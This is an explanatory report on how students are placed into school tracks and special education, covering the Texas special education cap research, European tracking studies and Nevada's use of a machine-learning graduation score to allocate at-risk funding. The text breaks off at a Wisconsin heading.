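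The sample was 227,555 students who were already in special education in fifth grade before the cap, so schools had identified all of them under the old rules. Each unit of exposure raised the chance of losing special education by ninth grade by 0.83 percentage points. For a fully exposed student in the average district, the increase was 3.7 points, or 13% relative to the roughly 27.5% of the sample who lost it. High school completion fell by 2.0 points from 71.8%, a relative drop of 2.7%, and college enrolment fell by 1.2 points from 32.7%, a relative drop of 3.6%.

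These averages include many students whose placement the cap did not affect. To estimate the effect on students who lost special education because of the cap, Ballis and Heath studied the 189,042 students with milder conditions, such as learning disabilities, who spent most of the day in regular classes. Among them, removals rose by 4.3 percentage points and high school completion fell by 2.2 points. If removal caused the whole fall, it lowered the removed students' chance of finishing high school by about 52 percentage points (2.2 divided by 4.3). The same calculation gives a drop of 38 points for college.

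These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 16 to 88 percentage points for high school and 3 to 73 for college. The division is also valid only if the cap harmed students solely by removing them from special education, and the results for general education students cast doubt on that. Their college enrolment fell by 0.9 points, or 1.6%, but the share of them in special education in ninth grade fell by only 0.7 points, so their own lost access can't explain the whole drop. Ballis and Heath suggest that these students also suffered when classmates lost classroom aides and other help.

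If college enrolment among students in special education fell by 0.9 points for similar reasons, the effect of their own removal would be about 17 points instead of 38. The estimate for high school completion changes less, from 52 to about 42, because completion in general education barely changed. Neither outcome fell for students with severe disabilities, whom districts could hardly remove, so it is unlikely that the districts under the most pressure were getting worse for everyone.

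### Lost teaching or a harder exam?

Texas required general education students to pass an exit exam to graduate, but schools could exempt students in special education. A student removed from special education might therefore have learned just as much and still missed a diploma. Chalkbeat noted that the evidence partly supported this explanation, since the removed students' attendance and test scores did not fall and they were no more likely to repeat a grade. Among students on the margin, removal raised the chance of taking the exit exam by about 70 percentage points.

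Ballis and Heath accept that the exam played a part but doubt that it explains the whole fall in graduation, which came from students who would very probably have taken the exam anyway. Among those who had sat ordinary state tests in fourth grade, enrolment had already dropped by eleventh grade, just before the first attempt at the exam. They also calculated that, in this group, 724 students in each fully exposed year lost special education and 407 fewer graduated. The exam could account for all 407 only if 56% of the 724 had failed it, and the usual failure rate among such students was 29%.

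Their results for 504 plans, which give a student accommodations such as extra time or seating near the teacher without special education, offer further evidence. Some Texas districts expanded these plans after 2005. In the quarter of districts where they grew most, removals from special education rose by 7.4 points and exam-taking by 6.7, yet high school completion fell by only 0.3, indistinguishable from zero. In the other districts, removals rose by half as much and completion fell by 2.6 points. If taking the exam were the main cause of lower completion, completion should have fallen more in the first group. No data show which students received the plans, and the districts that expanded them may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that students did better when some help continued.

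Parents' responses may account for part of the harm. Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa (2025), in *Sibling Spillovers and Special Education Access*, linked Texas birth records to school records. When one child was more likely to lose special education, a sibling in general education became 1.9 percentage points more likely to finish high school and 1.7 points more likely to enter college. Ballis and colleagues think parents moved time and money towards that sibling. The gains were larger in richer families, and the siblings tended to move to better schools.

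There is little evidence on how these children fare as adults. In a 2019 draft of *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, Ballis and Heath found no significant fall in college degrees or earnings six years after high school. They thought it was too early to tell, because the earnings of students who enter college and those who do not start to differ at about that point.

The study also leaves out children who never received support because schools refused them from the start. The researchers could not identify which students would have entered special education without the cap. *Texas Special Education Cap's Associations With Disability Identification Disparities* (2023) found that Black students and English learners in Texas became less likely to be identified for special education than similar students in neighbouring states. However, it controlled for achievement, which is the disputed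 step in research on group rates. Sarah Bebee, a lawyer with Disability Rights Texas, told Chalkbeat about clients in the juvenile justice system who were several grades behind and whose schools had never evaluated them.

### The cap on Black over-representation

Limiting Black over-representation in special education had the opposite effect. In *Special education: Beneficial to many, harmful to others*, a summary of both studies for the Brookings Institution, Ballis and Heath report that Black students already in special education became more likely to finish high school and enter college in districts under pressure to reduce the Black share. They used the same method, measuring pressure by how far a district was above the one-point limit.

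| Relative change | Enrolment cap, all students in special education | Enrolment cap, Black students in special education | Black over-representation cap, Black students in special education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from special education | +13% | +15% | +5.5% |
| High school completion | −2.7% | Small fall, weak evidence | +2% |
| College enrolment | −3.6% | Small fall, weak evidence | +4.6% |

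Black students in general education also gained. In relative terms, their high school completion rose by 1% and their college enrolment by 2.5%. Ballis and Heath call these gains small in *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education*. The cap on Hispanic over-representation had no similar effect.

Ballis and Heath infer that districts with a large Black over-representation had placed more Black students in special education without good reason, and that these students did better after leaving it. In this report's terms, the enrolment cap turned correct placements into missed ones, while the over-representation cap ended false placements. But nobody reassessed the children; the researchers deduced that the placements were false from the students' improved outcomes.

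One piece of outside evidence, from Florida, supports them. Education Next's *Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education* also reports that Black children there were placed in special education at high rates in mostly white schools and at low rates in mostly minority ones. If Texas was similar, some districts would have had too many Black children in special education even while Black children statewide were missing out on services. The exit exam also makes the gains more striking, because Black students who lost the special education label faced the same harder graduation rule as everyone else who lost it, and more of them graduated anyway.

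The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile with this reading. Figures in the enrolment cap study imply that about 23% of Black students in special education in fifth grade had left it by ninth grade. A 5.5% increase in that rate is about 1.3 extra removals for every 100 students. In the same study, about 68% of Black and Hispanic students with milder conditions finished high school and 31% entered college. Increases of 2% and 4.6% in those rates are each about 1.4 extra students for every 100. Removal could explain the whole gain only if nearly all the extra students removed graduated and went to college but would otherwise have dropped out. The base rates are approximate and the estimates have margins of error, but some of the improvement probably had another cause.

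The gains in general education point to the same conclusion, since most of those students never had a label to lose. The rating may have made districts pay more attention to how they treated all Black students, or outcomes for Black students may already have been improving in districts with high over-representation. A few general education students may also have avoided a false placement later. Chalkbeat had reported from an earlier paper by the same researchers that graduation and college enrolment among Black and Hispanic students in general education fell by about half a percentage point. That figure does not separate the effects of the caps, so the enrolment cap may have caused the fall.

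Even the part of the gain that did come from removal has several possible explanations. Districts under mild pressure might have released the students who were closest to leaving anyway. These students could have had a real disability at seven but no longer needed help at twelve, in which case the original placement was correct and the mistake was ending it too late. Or they might have had a disability throughout but been in poor programmes that taught them less than a regular class would have. That would still be misplacement, but better diagnosis would not have prevented it. Re-evaluation by people who did not know about the cap could have distinguished between these possibilities.

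The lack of an effect for Hispanic students is weak evidence about whether schools misplaced them. Among Texas fifth-graders, Black students made up 18.7% of those in special education and 13.8% of those outside it, while Hispanic students made up 41.2% and 43.0%. Because Hispanic students were not over-represented statewide, the limit probably forced few districts to change how they placed them.

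### Evidence from other places

Most other studies find that special education helps the average student who enters it, at least on tests. *Special Education Substantially Improves Learning* (Coffey, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) followed students in Massachusetts, Indiana and Connecticut whom schools first identified as needing special education between fourth and eighth grade. Their scores fell in the years before identification and rose afterwards. Within three years, scores were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher than if the earlier decline had continued. The gains were similar across disability categories and demographic groups. In Massachusetts, they also appeared on tests taken without special accommodations.

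The size of the gain depends on how the student would have done without services. Suppose a student's scores fall from −0.50 to −0.55 to −0.60, the school then provides services, and three years later the score is back at −0.50. If the score would otherwise have stayed at −0.60, the services added 0.10. If it would have kept falling at the same rate, to −0.75, they added 0.25. If the student was going through a bad spell and would have recovered anyway, they might have added nothing. Coffey and colleagues test different assumptions about the trend and still find gains under conservative ones. Earlier studies assumed flat scores and found smaller gains, of 0.11 standard deviations among students with learning disabilities in New York City (Schwartz and colleagues) and 0.04 in Kentucky.

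These averages have exceptions, several of which look like false placements. Coffey and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Curran and colleagues in which students labelled with an emotional disability, one of the labels that depend on staff judgement, scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher after leaving special education. Ballis and Heath describe a North Carolina study by Prenovitz in which special education lowered achievement. Schools there had begun to be judged under federal rules on the scores of their special education students, which gave them a reason to add stronger students to the group and drop weaker ones. The students added for the school's benefit were the least likely to gain from special education. Giving Compass, introducing an article by the education journalist Jill Barshay, describes a study of learning disabilities in which white and Asian students gained far more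 than Black students, whereas gains in the three states were uniform.

Long-run results are more mixed than test-score results. Chalkbeat mentions a study that compared students in special education with similar students outside it and found little evidence that special education improved high school graduation or adult income. Such comparisons can understate the benefit, because a teacher may refer a student for a difficulty that another student with the same scores and family background doesn't have.

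Caron (2025), in *The Short- and Long-Term Impacts of Expanding Public Education for Disabled Students*, studied the largest group of refused children. Between 1949 and 1980, every state passed a law requiring public schools to educate disabled children, many of whom schools had turned away. In 1967–68, only 36% of disabled children received the services they needed at school. Because states acted at different times, Caron could compare people who were young when their state's law took effect with people who were older. Disabled people who were below school age when the law took effect got about 0.23 more years of schooling than the older group and were about 20% less likely to have had no education. By their late twenties and early thirties, they were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have worked.

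Non-disabled people in the same states gained 0.24 years, as much as the disabled people the laws were meant to help. Caron attributes much of their gain to school spending, which rose by up to 15% per student. The gain for disabled people may therefore reflect better-funded schools as well as access to special education. The children who gained in Caron's study had often been out of school or without any support, so the study offers little evidence about a child with a mild reading difficulty whom two evaluators might classify differently.

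For a child like that, much depends on the alternative. Setren, whose work Ballis and Heath discuss, found that students with mild disabilities in Boston made large gains when they moved to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, even though many lost special education services in the move. The charter schools taught better overall. In Texas, the alternative was usually the same classroom without the help.

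### What an average hides from an AI system

An AI system that assigns students to a support track can look successful on average while it harms some of them. Suppose the track raises the chance of finishing high school by 10 percentage points for 900 students who need it and lowers it by 15 points for 100 who do not. The average gain is 7.5 points. If the school then lowers the cut-off and admits 200 more students, 150 of whom do not need the track, the chance of finishing falls by an average of 8.75 points for those 200. The average for all 1,200 is still a gain of 4.8 points.

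Predicting more accurately who will struggle does not solve this problem, because a student's risk of dropping out is different from how much the track would help that student. A system trained to rank students by risk may put some at the top whom the track cannot help. To place students near the cut-off well, the school would need to know how much the track changes their outcomes, and whether the effect differs by disability or by group. That is difficult to estimate even with good data. Ballis and Heath had the records of 189,042 Texas students and an abrupt change in policy to study, but they could only estimate that removal lowered high school completion by somewhere between 16 and 88 points.

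## Do people escape an early placement?

The Texas students lost their places in special education because a state agency wanted fewer children there. Under ordinary conditions, many children stay in the track where a school first put them. A long stay does not prove that the track is holding a child back, because a correctly placed child with a lasting difficulty would stay just as long.

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations for why experiences such as unemployment tend to recur in the same people. One is true state dependence, in which the experience itself changes a person's later chances, as when people lose skills during months without work. The other is heterogeneity, in which people differ from the start in lasting ways that nobody measured. Past unemployment then predicts future unemployment only because it is a sign of those differences.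 Heckman called this spurious state dependence.

Suppose that at seven, Ana goes into a support class and Ben into a regular one. At ten, Ana is still in the support class and reads two years behind Ben. She may have a severe reading disability that would have left her two years behind in either class. Or the two may have been equally able, but Ben guessed one more answer correctly on the placement test, and the support class covered half as much material. The school's records look the same in both cases, but only in the second did the placement cause the gap.

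Differences between children can also make a track seem harder to leave the longer a child stays in it, even when each child's chance of leaving stays the same. Imagine 100 children who enter a support track at age six. Fifty have a passing difficulty, and each year half of those still in the track leave. The other fifty have a lasting difficulty, and each year 5% of those still in the track leave. About 28% of the whole group leaves in the first year, but only 8% of the remaining children leave in the fifth, because nearly all the children with passing difficulties have already left.

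To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how Ana would have done in Ben's class. They can't observe that, so the closest they can get is to compare many similar students whom chance placed in different tracks. Random assignment creates such groups, as in a college placement trial that followed students for nine terms, but schools rarely allow it. Most of the evidence comes from chance differences in birth dates and test scores, or from counts of students who leave their track.

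### How often schools remove a special education label

The evidence on American special education consists mainly of counts. The Institute of Education Sciences, the federal Education Department's research arm, has published figures from around 2000. Of the children who received special education services in kindergarten in spring 1999, 49% were no longer eligible by third grade. Among children aged 6 to 12, 17% were no longer eligible after two years, compared with 5% of those aged 13 to 16. This decline with age resembles the example of the 100 children, so it doesn't prove that schools become more reluctant to remove a label the longer a child has had it.

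Children's chances of leaving special education depend heavily on their type of disability. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, 9% of the 6- to 12-year-olds labelled with a specific learning disability in December 1999 were out of special education by spring 2002. At that pace, about two thirds of children labelled at eight would still have the label at eighteen. Preschoolers leave faster. In a national sample, 14% had a special education plan in one school year and none in the next, and the Institute of Education Sciences gives a rate of 21% for those with speech impairments. More than half of the preschoolers in special education had speech or language impairments as their main disability, which helps explain why so many leave.

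Exit rates also differ by group and place. In the Texas records, Black students in special education were less likely than others to have left it by ninth grade. In New York City in the mid-1990s, 5% of special education students ever returned to general education, according to City Journal, a magazine that was harshly critical of the city's system. The article also reports that evaluators judged more than 85% of the children referred to them eligible for special education.

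Students who leave special education may still need it. SRI International's *Declassification* (2005), a federal study of students who left, separates those who no longer needed services from those who left for personal or circumstantial reasons and may still have needed them. The students whom Texas pushed out under its cap belong in the second group. *Examining Longitudinal Patterns of Special Education Service Receipt* followed 3,970 children from kindergarten to eighth grade and found four typical paths: never in special education, in it throughout, in it only later, and in it for a time. A count of children in special education in any one year mixes the last three groups.

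None of these figures measures how often children get stuck in the wrong placement. A removal rate of 5% could mean that schools labelled nearly everyone correctly, or that they seldom rechecked. A long stay may also be right for a child if the services are helping, as the test-score gains that Coffey and colleagues found suggest. To find out whether many of the children who stay are misplaced, someone would have to retest them. New York rarely did that in Hoffman's time, and today's law does not always require it.

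### Marginal students in Germany

In Germany, children go to one of three types of school after fourth grade, at about age ten. The low track leads to blue-collar apprenticeships, the medium track to white-collar ones, and the high track, or *Gymnasium*, to university. By ninth grade, average test scores in the high track are about one standard deviation above those in the medium track. Students are allowed to switch tracks during these years, but only about 2% do.

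Adults who completed the medium track earn about 16% more than those who completed the low track, and those who completed the high track earn about 23% more than those who completed the medium. These gaps also reflect the differences in ability and family background that led to the placements. *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice* (Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg, 2017) uses birth dates to isolate the effect of the track. Children born before 1 July typically start school a year earlier than those born on or after that date. Children born in July are therefore among the oldest in their class, so they tend to do better at ten and are more likely to enter a higher track. In recent cohorts from Bavaria and Hesse, July-born children were 5.2 percentage points more likely than June-born children to be in the high track at fourteen, and 4.2 points less likely to be in the low one.

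Month of birth affects track placement only for marginal students, whom schools are most likely to misplace. Strong students go to the *Gymnasium* and very weak students do not, regardless of when they were born. Dustmann and colleagues used social security records to study what became of the marginal students among West Germans born between 1961 and 1976.

July-born men earned almost exactly what June-born men did. After adjusting for the later age at which July-born men start work, the researchers found a wage gap from age thirty of between −0.1% and +0.03%, depending on the method. Birth date shifted only 3.9% of the older cohorts between tracks, so the researchers divided the gap by 0.039 to estimate the effect of attending a higher track. The two estimates are −2.5% and +0.9%, and their confidence intervals together run from −7.4% to +6.8%. A modest gain or loss is therefore possible,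 but not one close to the raw gaps of 16% and 23%. Time in work, unemployment and the chance of a white-collar job did not differ either.

Dustmann and colleagues attribute this to switching after middle school. The 5.2-point gap in high-track attendance at fourteen shrank to 2.0 points by graduation from a general *Gymnasium*. It disappeared when they also counted specialised high-track schools, which admit medium-track graduates after tenth grade and qualify them for university. The gap in medium- versus low-track attendance fell from 1.9 points to 0.3. Some students also moved the other way. Among high-track graduates, those born just after the cut-off date were about 0.7 points more likely not to complete college.

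So five or six years in a less demanding school did no lasting damage to the average marginal student's earnings, and the harm of a misplacement faded. Being old for one's class might bring other advantages, but these would make the higher track look better than it is, so they cannot explain a result of zero. A greater concern is that an average near zero could combine gains for some students with losses for others. The birth-date method also cannot measure the effects on children whom teachers badly misjudged, because their schools never considered them marginal.

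### Dutch students who moved up after a test

The Netherlands divides children into school tracks at about twelve. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) describes the three main tracks: *vwo*, which takes six years and leads to university; *havo*, which takes five and leads to college; and *vmbo*, a four-year vocational track with several levels. The primary school teacher recommends a track, and a student can start higher than recommended only in exceptional cases.

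*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2026) studies students who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016. Teachers gave provisional advice in March, and students took a national test in May. If the score pointed to a higher track than the teacher had advised, the teacher had to reconsider but could leave the advice unchanged. The paper compares students who scored exactly at the cut-off for reconsideration with students who scored one point lower. The two groups had similar families and schools, and whether a child gets one more question right is largely luck.

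Scoring that point made students at the cut-off 4.4 percentage points more likely, years later, to finish a higher track than the one their teacher had first advised. Ichino and colleagues sort students into types by whether they would finish the higher track from each starting point. Always High students finish it wherever they start, Always Low students never finish it, and Helpable students finish it only if a teacher recommends it. Their estimates imply roughly the following for every 1,000 students who scored exactly at the cut-off.

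| Students moved up because of the extra point | Number |
|---|---|
| Finished the higher track, and would not have done so from the lower one (Helpable) | 44 |
| Finished the higher track, and would have done so anyway (Always High) | 15 |
| Did not finish the higher track (Always Low) | 51 |
| Total | 110 |

Nearly half of the students who moved up could not finish the harder track, so the revised advice misplaced them and they had to change tracks later. But of the 59 who could finish it, about three quarters would have missed it if they had started lower. This path dependence at the margin is strong enough to count as lock-in for those students. In Germany, by contrast, birth dates had no detectable effect on who finished a high track.

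The study can't show how common lock-in is among all students near the cut-off, because teachers left most of their recommendations unchanged. About 26% would finish the higher track with either recommendation. The share who would finish it only with a higher recommendation could be from 4% to 68%. Ichino and colleagues therefore state their main results as minimums. Revising advice after the test moved up at least 6% of the Helpable students and at least 7% of the Always Low.

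Whether upgrades are worthwhile depends on how one weighs the two errors. A student who starts too high has to change track, while one who starts too low may go through life with a lesser qualification. Ichino and colleagues conclude that banning upgrades would be justified only if one gave unrealistically heavy weight to the short-term harm of changing track. This holds for students as a whole but is less certain in *havo*, where upgrades do net harm if a failed upgrade is considered more than about 0.3 times as bad as a missed one, which is not an extreme view.

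The calculation also assumes that the test score affects students only through the teacher's advice, but a good score might also encourage a child or lead parents to push for a move later. For one vocational group in the 2016 cohort, the estimated direct effect was 10 points, more than the entire gain in completion that the main method gave. Allowing for such an effect barely changed the minimums for all students. Teachers had been less likely to recommend immigrant students and those from poorer families for a harder track that they could complete, and access to test scores narrowed this disadvantage.

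*The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers* (2023) examines the same rule but considers a fourth type of student, the slow starter, who has high ability but low achievement at twelve. This student does well at first with teaching at a lower level and then moves up, but would struggle and drop down if placed directly in the harder track. A student who moves up may therefore have been placed correctly at first, so the number of students who change track is a poor measure of how many were misplaced. The official advice to teachers to choose the higher track when in doubt would harm slow starters. Ichino and colleagues assume there are no slow starters, noting that earlier estimates could not rule out a share of zero.

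The 2023 paper estimates that for between 40% and 100% of upgraded students, the track they were in by the fourth year depended on where they started, mostly to their benefit. Its evidence was consistent with teachers who were unbiased but made many errors. A later version, summarised in a seminar abstract (Tinbergen Institute's *The Quality of School Track Assignment Decisions by Teachers* (2025)), is more critical of teachers. Students who were moved up by a nudge in doubtful cases benefited strongly, whereas the nudge should have made little difference if teachers had weighed the options well. Either teachers misjudged what students could do or they were not aiming at the best long-term result. This is compatible with the many failed upgrades in the table, because students who fail in the higher track usually end up in the track where the teacher would have put them, while most capable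 students who start too low do not move up.

### Sets in England and special schools in the Czech Republic

Many English secondary schools teach mathematics in sets, which are classes grouped by attainment. Connolly and colleagues (2019), in *The misallocation of students to academic sets in maths*, compared the sets of more than 9,000 pupils aged 11 and 12 with the sets implied by their national test scores from primary school. Nearly a third were in a different set, some higher and some lower. Black pupils were more likely than white pupils, and girls more likely than boys, to be in a lower set than their scores implied. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since the test has its own error and teachers know things it doesn't measure, but random error alone would not produce these differences between groups.

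A school can move a misplaced pupil to another set at any time, but if a lower set covers less material, moving up gets harder each term because the pupil has more to catch up on. The national examination at sixteen then formalizes the difference with two tiers, and a pupil entered for the foundation tier cannot get more than a grade 5 out of 9.

In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, eighteen Roma children from Ostrava challenged their placement between 1996 and 1999 in "special schools" meant for children with intellectual disabilities. Schools placed children there on the basis of psychological tests and with a parent's consent. By the applicants' figures, more than half of the city's Roma children attended special schools, compared with fewer than 2% of other children. These schools taught a reduced curriculum, and until the law changed in 2000, their pupils could mostly go on only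 to vocational training.

In 2007 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by thirteen votes to four that the placements of Roma children were discriminatory. The majority doubted that the tests took account of the children's circumstances, and it did not accept that a parent's signature could excuse discrimination. The court did not estimate lost earnings, and poverty and prejudice would have hurt many of these children in any school. Even so, a legal bar between one stage of education and the next would make a wrong placement last, because a child whom the tests misjudged at seven would still lack the entry requirement at fifteen, whatever they had learned in the meantime.

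### What makes a placement reversible

In Germany, medium-track students have a natural chance to try again at about sixteen, when they complete a qualification and can move to a higher type of school if they want to continue. Matthewes and Borgna (2025), in *De-tracking at the margin*, found that attainment rose where new vocational high schools, which provide such a route, opened. This suggests that the route itself matters. They think the schools make it easier, or make it seem easier, for late bloomers to move up.

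Dutch students can also move up by completing one track and then entering the next, which is called stacking. This takes a year longer than starting in the higher track, which makes it less useful as a second chance. *Types of Tracking and Upward Mobility* (2026) reports that students from better-off families are more likely to reach a pre-academic certificate by stacking. In Germany, universities had to admit students mainly on their marks, regardless of the type of high-track school they came from, and state funding kept schools fairly equal in quality.

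Leaving a placement can mean losing the benefits that come with the label. An assistant principal in New York told City Journal that parents often kept children in more restrictive settings for fear of losing disability payments. By contrast, the loss of Hoffman's payments led the school to test him again.

Early misplacement also does more harm as teaching in the tracks grows further apart. *Access, Achievements, and Aspirations* (Bach, Klein and McNamara, 2024) found that attending Hungary's highest track raised test scores within two years, regardless of earlier achievement. Students in other tracks therefore have more to make up the longer they wait to move up. Teaching neighbouring tracks together delays that gap. *Types of Tracking and Upward Mobility* found that Dutch students were more likely to earn the pre-academic certificate if they attended a mixed track that included the pre-academic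 level, and it recommends reversing the decline of such classes.

New evidence helps only if someone can act on it. A computer marks the Dutch test, so teachers cannot influence the result. But in the years that Ichino and colleagues studied, students chose their secondary schools before the scores arrived. At each level of advice, teachers moved up fewer than one in five of the students who scored exactly at the cut-off, and a poor score could not lower the advice. American reevaluations can change a placement in either direction, but a team that reviews only the existing file will mostly see the results of its own earlier decision.

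These comparisons don't show which features matter most, because each country combines several of them. The German study follows people into their thirties and forties, but the Dutch studies stop at about the end of secondary school, so the Dutch students who missed a higher qualification may still catch up in earnings. The German case is the best evidence that the effects of an early misplacement can fade completely, but it involved students on the borderline between tracks, later schools that would admit them, and a diploma that universities had to accept.

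Software could make movement between tracks easier or harder. Many American schools now give pupils extra help in tiers and regularly check whether they still need it. Kozleski (2026), in *Redesigning Special Education*, sees promise in tools that monitor pupils' progress continuously, which would supply new evidence far more often than once every three years. But Kozleski also warns that dashboards, risk scores and automated grouping may entrench the separation of pupils when they apply the tiers rigidly.

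## Where does AI now help decide who goes into which track?

Software influences some placement decisions more than others. In Nevada, a law ties school funding to a machine-learning score, and nobody reviews the individual student first. In Wisconsin, schools receive a computer's estimate of which pupils may not graduate, and staff decide how to respond. Special education teachers use language models to draft plans, which a team of professionals and parents must then finalize. Colleges have tried using algorithms to place new students in mathematics and English, and tutoring programs choose a pupil's next exercise.

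How much a score influences decisions depends on the rules for using it. Districts in several states use the same score that determines funding in Nevada, but only to identify students who might need attention.

### How a score replaced family income in Nevada

Nevada rewrote its school funding formula in 2019 to pay schools extra for students with greater needs, including those "at risk". The *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* defined an at-risk pupil as one eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, unless the State Board of Education chose another measure.

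The lunch measure was becoming less useful. Lieberman (2024) explains in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* that federal rules let a school offer free meals to all its students once a quarter of them qualify. Officials expected the count to reach 380,000, or more than 78% of the state's students. The measure also missed some students. Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that opposes the new method, concedes in *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students* that families of high school students often don't apply for free lunches even when they qualify.

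The replacement came from Infinite Campus, whose software every Nevada district already used to record attendance, behaviour and grades. Its Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score estimates how likely a student is to graduate on time, based on earlier students with similar records. The model uses about 70 to 75 facts about each student, including test scores, household size, recorded misbehaviour and how often the student and parents log in to check grades. In early 2024 it also used race and gender, which the company was considering removing. Scores run from 50 to 150 and can change daily, and the company retrains the model about once a year.

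Around 1 October each year, the state finds the score that separates the lowest fifth of students from the rest. In the first year it was 72. Schools received an extra $3,137 for each student who scored 72 or below and nothing extra for a student who scored 73. David Knight, who studies school finance at the University of Washington, told Lieberman that the state should have reduced the money gradually as scores rose. He also said that no research shows how much more it costs to educate a student with a score of 72.

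At-risk status changes a school's budget but does not move a student to another classroom. It still works as a track because the Nevada Legislature (2026) requires schools to spend the money only on services for at-risk students, such as free summer classes, extra teaching outside school hours or a reading centre. These services can also include training teachers and hiring staff, so a school can obey the law without giving a particular at-risk student anything new.

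The number of students who brought in at-risk money fell 78%, from 288,000 in 2022–23 to 63,000 in 2023–24. The second figure is about 13% of the state's 485,000 students, although the cut-off covers the lowest-scoring 20%, or 97,000. A student who falls into several categories brings in only the largest single payment, so the other 34,000 or so were funded as English learners or special education students instead.

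Mater Academy of Nevada, a group of three charter schools with nearly 4,000 students, went from about 1,700 students classified as at-risk to 45. Another charter school leader had three among 800 students. The formula uses the previous year's count, and all three had already graduated.

State officials defended the change as a way to give useful sums to fewer students. Split among 288,000 students, the $198.7 million at-risk budget would have come to about $690 each. Megan Peterson, the state's deputy superintendent for school finance, put the amount under the old count even lower, at under $300, and argued that a school can do nothing for a student with $200. Clark County's finance chief thought people would not be arguing over definitions if the basic payment per student were $20,000.

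It is unclear who chose the cut-off. Infinite Campus's founder, Charlie Kratsch, told Lieberman that the company builds the score and lets customers set the cut-off. But Nevada adopted the company's boundary for "medium risk", which was the lowest fifth. According to Educate Nevada Now, when members of the state's Commission on School Funding asked in 2022 who had chosen the limits, the education department replied that the information was proprietary and that Infinite Campus had developed it. In later testimony, Educate Nevada Now (2024) described a promotional video in which the company offered to adjust the score to the number of students the customer wanted to serve. The group has an interest in making the change look like a budget cut, but a cut-off defined as a fixed share of students limits spending whatever the students need.

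### Whom the score selects

Infinite Campus told Nevada that its predictions were right about 95% of the time. In recent years about 19% of Nevada students had not graduated on time, so predicting success for everyone would have been right about 81% of the time. If the 95% applied to Nevada's cut-off, the score would be a very good screen. Of 1,000 students, 190 would not graduate on time and the score would flag 200. With 50 errors in all, 170 flags would be correct, 30 would be false, and the score would miss 20 students.

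However, the figure is the vendor's own average, and Kratsch said accuracy varies with age. The model has more information about a ninth-grader who has always lived in the state than about a third-grader. The head of one school that teaches all grades said most of its at-risk money went to its elementary students, whose outcomes the model predicts least accurately.

The state later commissioned a study from WestEd, a research organisation. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen et al., 2025) describes which students were labelled at risk in 2023–24 but assumes, without testing, that the score is accurate. The model labelled 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of white students and 4% of Asian students. It labelled 24% of boys and 17% of girls, yet some school leaders believed that it gave girls lower scores than boys with comparable records. Both could be true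 if boys' records were worse on average.

A high rate of labelling means something different here than it did in the dispute over special education, because the label brings money. If Black students are less likely to graduate on time for any reason, including poor schools, a score that predicts graduation should label more of them. Too many false flags would waste some money on students who would have graduated anyway. But the rates alone can't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates any group's risk.

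Students with the label had much lower test scores. In English, 60% were at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of other students. If a fifth of the tested students had the label, then of every 100 students, about 12 were at the lowest level with the label and about 21 were at the lowest level without it, so almost two thirds of the weakest readers were not labelled. Some of them got help as English learners or special education students, and many will graduate despite reading poorly. Paul Johnson, the finance chief of a rural district, asked whether schools exist only to prevent students from failing to graduate.

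Nobody has measured how the at-risk money affects students. The nearest evidence concerns extra support for the state's lowest-rated schools, which 39% of at-risk students attend. WestEd's *Nevada's At-risk Indicator* (2025) compares schools on either side of the rating threshold. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the support raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all students but 0.20 for those at risk. In English the gains were 0.29 and 0.08, though the gain for at-risk students could be zero. The estimates for at-risk students are imprecise, but they fit the concern that the students at greatest risk do not always benefit most from extra help.

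### A label that changes every year

Of the 63,047 students who brought in at-risk funding in the 2022–23 count, 47% no longer did a year later. Almost as many other students replaced them, so the total barely changed.

| Reason for the change | Students who lost eligibility | Students who gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Left or entered Nevada's public schools | 10,428 (17%) | 7,361 (12%) |
| Began or stopped being funded as English learners or special education students | 1,996 (3%) | 738 (1%) |
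| Score crossed the cut-off | 16,984 (27%) | 19,055 (30%) |
| Total | 29,408 (47%) | 27,154 (43%) |

Many of those losses were not caused by the model. Excluding the students who left the public schools or moved to another kind of funding leaves 50,623, and the scores of about a third of them rose above the cut-off within a year.

Nevada reassesses students every October, so they aren't locked into a label as Hoffman was. Hoffman needed that kind of regular retesting, but a label that lasts only a year can also misplace people. A student with a lasting need may bring in money for a tutor in fourth grade and none in fifth.

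In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (May 2026), Educate Nevada Now attributes the turnover to students doing better with the extra help, rising above the cut-off and losing the help. That may happen in time, but it can't explain much of the turnover in the table, because the first money based on the score reached schools in 2023–24 and the second count took place in October 2023, a few weeks after classes began. More likely causes are ordinary ups and downs in grades and attendance, changes in other students' scores, which move the cut-off, and the retraining of the model. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

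The turnover is compatible with the claim of 95% accuracy. When a label covers a small share of people, a model can be right about nearly everyone and still reverse a third of its labels. About 36,000 students, or 7.4% of all students in the state, crossed the line in either direction. If the label is a prediction that a student will not graduate on time, one of the two years' predictions must be wrong for each of them. That implies an average error rate of at least 3.7% a year, which is within the 5% that the company admits.

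Tanner and colleagues compared the score with direct certification, which identifies children whose families already receive certain public benefits. Under direct certification, 28% of students would have lost at-risk status in a year, compared with 47% under the score, and only 12% would have lost it because their own circumstances had changed. The gap was wider in some districts, such as Washoe County, which lost 36% of its at-risk students under the score and would have lost 7% under direct certification. Direct certification is steadier partly because family poverty changes slowly, but it covers many more students and so would spread the same money more thinly.

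### Wisconsin's warnings to schools

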